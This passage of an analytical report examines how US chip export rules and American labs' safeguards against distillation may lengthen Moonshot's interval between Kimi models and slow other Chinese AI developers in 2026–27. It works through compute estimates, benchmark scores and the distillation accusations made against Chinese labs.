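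If K3's main run took a quarter of the project's total compute, a single block of 750 H100s would need about four years for the whole project, using the lower estimate for its training text. To finish in six months, Moonshot would need about 6,100 H100s running continuously. Tencent Technology guesses that Moonshot has thousands of chips of the H100's generation, or their equivalent, but no large installation of Nvidia's Blackwell racks. The two estimates are compatible, though neither is based on Moonshot's own figures.

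Some of the other work needs little computing power. To choose the number of attention heads in K2 (the parts that compare tokens with one another), Moonshot trained a series of small models. The largest of these runs took 9 × 10²⁰ operations, about 1/3,400 of K2's main run, and 750 H100s could finish it in 50 minutes. Moonshot could run many tests like this in separate data centres, each below the US limit, because the small models don't need to exchange data.

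Small models don't reveal every problem, however. The instability that led Moonshot to develop MuonClip appeared when it trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Moonshot also used a language model to rewrite some of K2's training text in different words. This can help a model learn more from the same text, but it requires inference compute that the six-operations rule doesn't count. In one test, a model trained on ten passes through the original text answered 23.8% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained on a single pass through ten rewritten versions answered 28.9% correctly.

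Post-training also requires much more computation than it used to. Xu reports that Moonshot created 51.2 million sandboxes while training and testing K3. A sandbox is a temporary, isolated computer in which the model can install programs, edit files and run tests. Spread over the 170 days between K2.5 and K3, that would be about 300,000 a day. A sandbox could spend up to 98% of its time waiting for the model's next step, so Moonshot froze it while it waited and restored it in as little as 49 milliseconds. The long waits suggest that AI chips, rather than ordinary processors, limit the speed of this work, which is a reason to think that c is fairly high in post-training too.

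AI assistance may raise c further. When K3 writes software that engineers used to write, the part of the interval that doesn't depend on chips gets shorter. Releases then come faster when compute is plentiful, but losing compute lengthens the interval by a larger percentage.

### What could make the forecast too pessimistic

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods would make up for losing half the chips in less than five months. Moonshot AI reports a slower improvement, about 2.5 times between its K2 and K3 models, which came out a year apart. At that rate, making up for the same loss would take about nine months.

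The two figures aren't directly comparable. Moonshot defines its figure as the intelligence it gets from each unit of compute with the best balance of model size and training text. Ho and colleagues combined scores from many tests into one scale and compared them with training compute, so their estimate can include gains from post-training and better data that Moonshot's may leave out.

Efficiency gains would shorten the forecast delay only if they came faster than before, or if Moonshot accepted a smaller improvement from K3 to K4. Moonshot was already improving its methods when it released a major model every six months, and it used the gains to make better models rather than to release them sooner.

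A smaller K4 would help more directly. The main run's length is proportional to active parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, so halving that product would make up for losing half the chips. With K3's 104 billion active parameters and the same amount of text, K4's main run would need less than half the compute of the larger K4 in the table. Moonshot could still improve the model with better data and longer post-training.

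Moonshot could also keep refining K3. China Daily reports that one refinement, K3.1 Pro, was much better than K3 at programming, financial research and 3D design. With another refinement or two, Moonshot could keep customers for much of a twelve-month gap between major models, though each would probably improve the model less than the last unless Moonshot kept adding compute.

Moonshot could move chips from inference to training. If it lost half its training compute but replaced a fifth of that loss with inference chips, f would fall from 50% to 40%. With c at 1, the interval would then be 10 months instead of 12. But in July Moonshot gave priority to its subscribers, and taking chips back from them would cost it revenue just before its planned stock market listing.

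Moonshot could free some chips without turning customers away by making inference more efficient. Its FlashKDA software runs Kimi Delta Attention on an H20 between 1.72 and 2.22 times as fast as earlier software while the model reads a prompt. The software speeds up only one part of serving K3, so the total saving is smaller. The freed H20s would help mainly with reinforcement learning.

### What could make it too optimistic

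A larger K4 could lengthen the interval even if Moonshot lost no chips. If K4 needs s times as much compute as K3, the formula becomes 6(1 − c) + 6cs/(1 − f). If everything grew as much as the main run in the table, s would be 2.25 and the interval would be 13.5 months with c at 1, or 9.75 months with c at 0.5. This is why Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips for K4 in July.

Losing half its chips as well would make the interval 27 months if c is 1 and 16.5 months if c is 0.5. These results fit "twelve months or longer" but not the mid-2027 estimate for K4. Either Moonshot expects to train a smaller model than it planned in July, or it expects to replace much of what it loses.

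Moving to different chips would also add a delay. Three months spent adapting and checking software would extend a nine-month interval to twelve months if Moonshot couldn't do other useful work in the meantime. K3 could do some of the software adaptation. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that, in tests, K3 optimised four important kernels in 24 hours and cut the running time of the one for Kimi Delta Attention by 73.6%. The tests covered Nvidia's H200 and a chip from another supplier. Moonshot would still have to check such kernels before a long run.

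K3's design should make such a move somewhat easier. It sends each token to 16 experts in a layer, twice as many as K2, which would normally double the data that chips have to exchange. According to Tencent Technology, Moonshot halved the data sent to each expert, from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, so the total per layer stayed the same. But K3 has 93 layers to K2's 61, so the total for the whole model rose by about half.

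The formula also treats all chips as interchangeable. If the overseas chips include Moonshot's only large, well-connected cluster, losing a third of the company's compute could stop pre-training altogether until it found another such cluster. The delay would then depend on how soon one became available.

### Releasing on time and staying competitive

The interval depends partly on which model Moonshot decides to call K4. It could release a heavily refined K3 under that name in January 2027 and keep its six-month interval, or wait until July for a larger model trained from scratch. Customers would care more about how the new model compared with its rivals than about its name.

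K3's lead over other Chinese models was small. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026), a study of the structure of AI models' reasoning, lists scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. K3 scored 157.4, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 155.6, and an updated version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 155.3. DeepSeek's model solved 29 of 30 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and K3 solved 28.

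The same list shows how quickly such a lead can disappear. Moonshot gained 11.4 points between K2 Thinking in November 2025 and K3 in July 2026, or about 1.4 a month. DeepSeek's original V4-Pro, from April, scored 149.1. Its update, labelled 0813, presumably for 13 August, scored 6.2 points higher after about four months. At that pace, DeepSeek would catch up with K3 in about six weeks. K3.1 Pro has since improved Moonshot's position, but an extra six months without a new flagship would be a long time for a company whose lead amounts to a month or two of progress.

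The US rule restricts Chinese rivals too, so some of them may slow down along with Moonshot. American developers don't face that restriction, and OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing services in 2026. K3 trailed the best American models at launch. To avoid falling further behind, K4 would have to improve on K3 by as much as the American models improve between the two launches, so a later release would have to improve more.

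Moonshot could stay on schedule by releasing a smaller K4 in January and still fall further behind. K3 scored 6.3 points higher than K2.6, the refinement released about three months earlier. If K4 beats K3.1 Pro by only a point or two, the lost compute will have weakened the model even if it didn't delay the release.

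## Delays at other Chinese developers, and the part played by blocked distillation

Moonshot's longer interval is only a forecast, but some other Chinese developers were already behind schedule in November 2026. Their delays would make the forecast more believable if a shortage of chips caused them. But American developers had also made it harder to train on their models' answers, which can slow a company even if it has lost no chips.

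The Business Times cited two unnamed people on Z.AI's delay. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) relayed statements by Tencent and Alibaba from a Bloomberg Technology broadcast, along with the views of Wei Sun, an AI analyst at the research firm Counterpoint.

| Developer | What is slowing | Who says so | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5, from November 2026 to the end of the year, and possibly to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Two unnamed people, in The Business Times | Partly distillation safeguards so far; the US rule for any further delay |
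| Tencent | Its next-generation model | The company, relayed by EconoTimes | US chip curbs, according to Sun |
| Alibaba | Growth of its cloud business, until 2028 | The company, relayed by EconoTimes | US chip curbs, according to Sun |
| Moonshot | Kimi K4, to around the middle of 2027 | One unnamed person, in Reuters | A complete loss of overseas compute, which has not happened |

### Z.AI's missed date

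The US rule is unlikely to have caused Z.AI to miss its November date. BIS announced the rule on 15 November, when a model due that month should have been almost finished, and data centres already serving Z.AI could continue until February. The rule could explain only the possible slip into 2027, although EconoTimes reports that Z.AI delayed the model because of the latest restrictions. One of the two people blamed the delay so far partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

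"Partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.AI based GLM-5.4. A developer's first model of that size can easily be a month or two late for ordinary engineering reasons.

Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, its customers may hardly notice the wait for GLM-5.5.

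Z.AI also depends less on foreign data centres than Moonshot does. It has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). The US rule should therefore hurt Moonshot more. If Z.AI ends up just as late, something other than lost overseas compute is probably slowing it.

### Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek

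Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow. It had been renting chips in Asian data centres before the rule, and it is not among the seven Chinese developers that Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses of distilling its Claude models without permission. A chip shortage therefore explains Tencent's delay more easily than blocked distillation does. But in EconoTimes' account the link to chip curbs comes from Sun, and Tencent could have distilled other companies' models, or Claude without Anthropic noticing.

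Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its previous pace in 2028, but this forecast gives little indication of how often the company will release models. Alibaba also plans to train its next-generation model on Chinese chips. If it succeeds, doing the same would look less risky for Moonshot, though the two companies would then be competing for the chips.

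There is little evidence of a delay at DeepSeek. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Z.AI as companies with stalled flagship models, but its example is Z.AI's GLM-5.5. DeepSeek had released an upgraded V4.1-Flash on 17 October. Sun thinks DeepSeek could be better placed than its rivals because it has focused on efficient software and hardware design and has used Huawei chips for some of its training and inference.

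### How distillation saves compute

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power on hard tasks because most of the model's attempts fail. If K3 succeeded once in every hundred tries, and each try took 50,000 tokens, Moonshot would have to generate 5 trillion tokens to collect one success on each of a million hard tasks. That would take about 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the lower estimate for K3's main training run. A stronger model that solved every task on the first attempt could supply the same million solutions in 50 billion tokens.

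At $50 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5, those solutions would cost $2.5 million. Renting B300s to make the hundred million attempts would cost about $2.3 million at the late November price if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. They usually run less efficiently than that when generating text, so the real cost would be higher. Even at equal cost, distillation has a large advantage for a Chinese company short of chips, because it uses an American company's computing power to generate the solutions.

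Stronger models can also write practice tasks, grade answers and clean training data, which saves engineers' time as well as compute. Anthropic says Z.AI used Claude for all three.

Distillation helps much less with pre-training. A developer still needs chips to train a base model capable enough to learn from the answers. Blocking distillation should therefore mainly slow post-training, and losing large clusters should mainly slow pre-training.

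### The accusations against Moonshot

Anthropic first accused Moonshot of distilling Claude on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, made through hundreds of fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

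The requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, using tools, operating computers and understanding images. Four weeks earlier, Moonshot had released K2.5, which added image processing to the K2 family. The overlap suggests a connection, but most developers were working on the same abilities at the time.

In July the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. That week Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, called K3 "pretty good" but said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in claiming some credit for a competitor's success, so it probably didn't yet have clear evidence.

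Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its new architecture, along with better training methods and data. Outsiders can confirm the architecture from the published model, but they can't tell what text Moonshot trained it on, and the better data could include another model's answers.

Anthropic published much larger figures on 10 September. It counted about 190 million exchanges across five developers: 151 million for Alibaba, 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Z.AI and 0.4 million for Xiaomi. The periods differ, so the totals are hard to compare. DeepSeek's exchanges took place over 14 days, at about 860,000 a day. Moonshot's would average about 250,000 a day if spread over all of May, June and July.

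Some of Moonshot's exchanges may have come too late to help K3, which it released on 16 July. Anthropic also says the campaigns targeted its Opus models, so its account gives little direct support to the White House's claim about Fable.

If answers averaged 10,000 tokens, 23 million of them would total 230 billion tokens, about 1.5% of the text Moonshot used to pre-train K2. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it would be a very large set of post-training examples. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could considerably improve coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

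Anthropic also said that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude, shown the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of those answers for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests. Forwarding about 30,000 requests a day would hardly have relieved Moonshot's shortage of inference chips, so collecting training data seems a likelier motive.

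Two days before Anthropic published these figures, US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. Anthropic can count requests to Claude, but only the Chinese developers know how much their models improved as a result.

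OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, the step-by-step working that leads to an answer. Such an attempt would show that Moonshot wanted this material, but not how much it obtained.

A month later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. According to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), the models were DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and both companies had used Astra's answers "heavily".

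K3.1 Pro is the best evidence that distillation speeds up Moonshot's releases. OpenAI released Astra in early September and K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, so Moonshot had at most about seven weeks to collect Astra's answers and train on them. K3.1 Pro was much better than K3, but Moonshot had also given it far more post-training compute, and nobody has published a test that separates the effect of distillation from that of the extra compute.

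### What the safeguards changed

American developers look for suspicious patterns of use and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic also asks some customers to prove their identity, and it shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text.

A person familiar with Moonshot said that such safeguards had slowed its work, Constantin reports. Moonshot had therefore begun distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases were attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

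Moonshot's release dates show no slowdown up to October. K3.1 Pro followed K3 about as quickly as earlier refinements had followed the models they improved. If Moonshot relied heavily on Astra for K3.1 Pro, OpenAI's safeguards were still failing to block much of the distillation in September and October. The safeguards may have become much more effective since then, or they may have slowed work on K4, which outsiders can't see yet.

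Chinese developers have usually adapted quickly. According to Anthropic, Z.AI gave up distilling Fable's cybersecurity skills and moved to two other American models whose safeguards it considered weaker. Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during an earlier distillation campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta looks like the same response. Moonshot will probably lose some time and quality, but it can keep distilling unless those companies also tighten their safeguards.

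### How far Chinese models may fall behind

The most specific estimate is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. It appears in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which mentions both export controls and the distillation crackdown.

A nine-month gap can result from a shorter delay if the developer was already behind. If K4 would have been three months behind the best American models in January 2027, releasing the same model in July would put it nine months behind. The figure is therefore compatible with Moonshot's forecast, but it would also fit a shorter delay for a developer that started further behind.

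Sun thinks the gap could widen over the next two years as American companies adopt more powerful Nvidia chips, and that companies that mainly develop AI models, such as Moonshot and Z.AI, will struggle most. Sun argues that Chinese chips can handle some inference, but that training the best models requires the most advanced processors. EconoTimes cites an estimate that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 10%. Chinese companies have partly made up for this by renting chips abroad and distilling American models, both of which have become harder.

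There are also reasons to expect a small or short slowdown. GLM-5.4 suggests that a developer can keep improving its products while a larger model is late. Alibaba expects its cloud business to recover by 2028. A company that distils competitors' models has more to learn from them as they pull further ahead, which should help it catch up as long as it can still get the models' answers.

Analysts were also too pessimistic recently. K3 arrived about six months before they expected a Chinese model of its strength, an error as large as the forecast delay to K4. But they were judging Moonshot under looser restrictions, so the same mistake may not happen again.

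### Separating the two causes

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the US government and American AI companies simultaneously clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long used. This overlap makes it hard to tell which restriction caused a particular delay.

The two restrictions also make each other worse. Suppose that without distillation, Moonshot needs 25% more compute to produce the same model, so the compute-limited work would take 1.25 times as long with all its chips. If it could still distil but lost half its chips, the work would take twice as long. With both restrictions, it would take 2.5 times as long. That delay is larger than the two separate delays added together, so part of it can't be attributed to either restriction alone.

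Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation. Moonshot could have many answers from Google's models and still lack the compute to make good use of them.

Moonshot attributes the forecast doubling to lost overseas compute alone. But its six-month interval dates from a period when, if the accusations are right, it was also distilling American models on a large scale. If the safeguards against distillation hold, the interval could grow even if Moonshot keeps every chip. A K4 release in mid-2027 would then seem to confirm the forecast, even though blocked distillation had caused much of the delay.

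Tencent's case suggests that a chip shortage is slowing at least one large company, and Z.AI's suggests that blocked distillation can contribute to a missed date. But none of the other developers is known to have lost all its overseas computing power, so their delays can't show how long Moonshot would need between major models after a complete cut-off.

Releases in 2027 should make the cause of the delays clearer. If refinements like K3.1 Pro keep arriving every three or four months while new base models are delayed, a shortage of large clusters is the more likely cause. If the refinements slow down as well, blocked distillation becomes a better explanation, though a severe chip shortage could have the same effect. If Z.AI releases GLM-5.5 before the US rule's February deadline, the rule probably had little to do with that model's delay.
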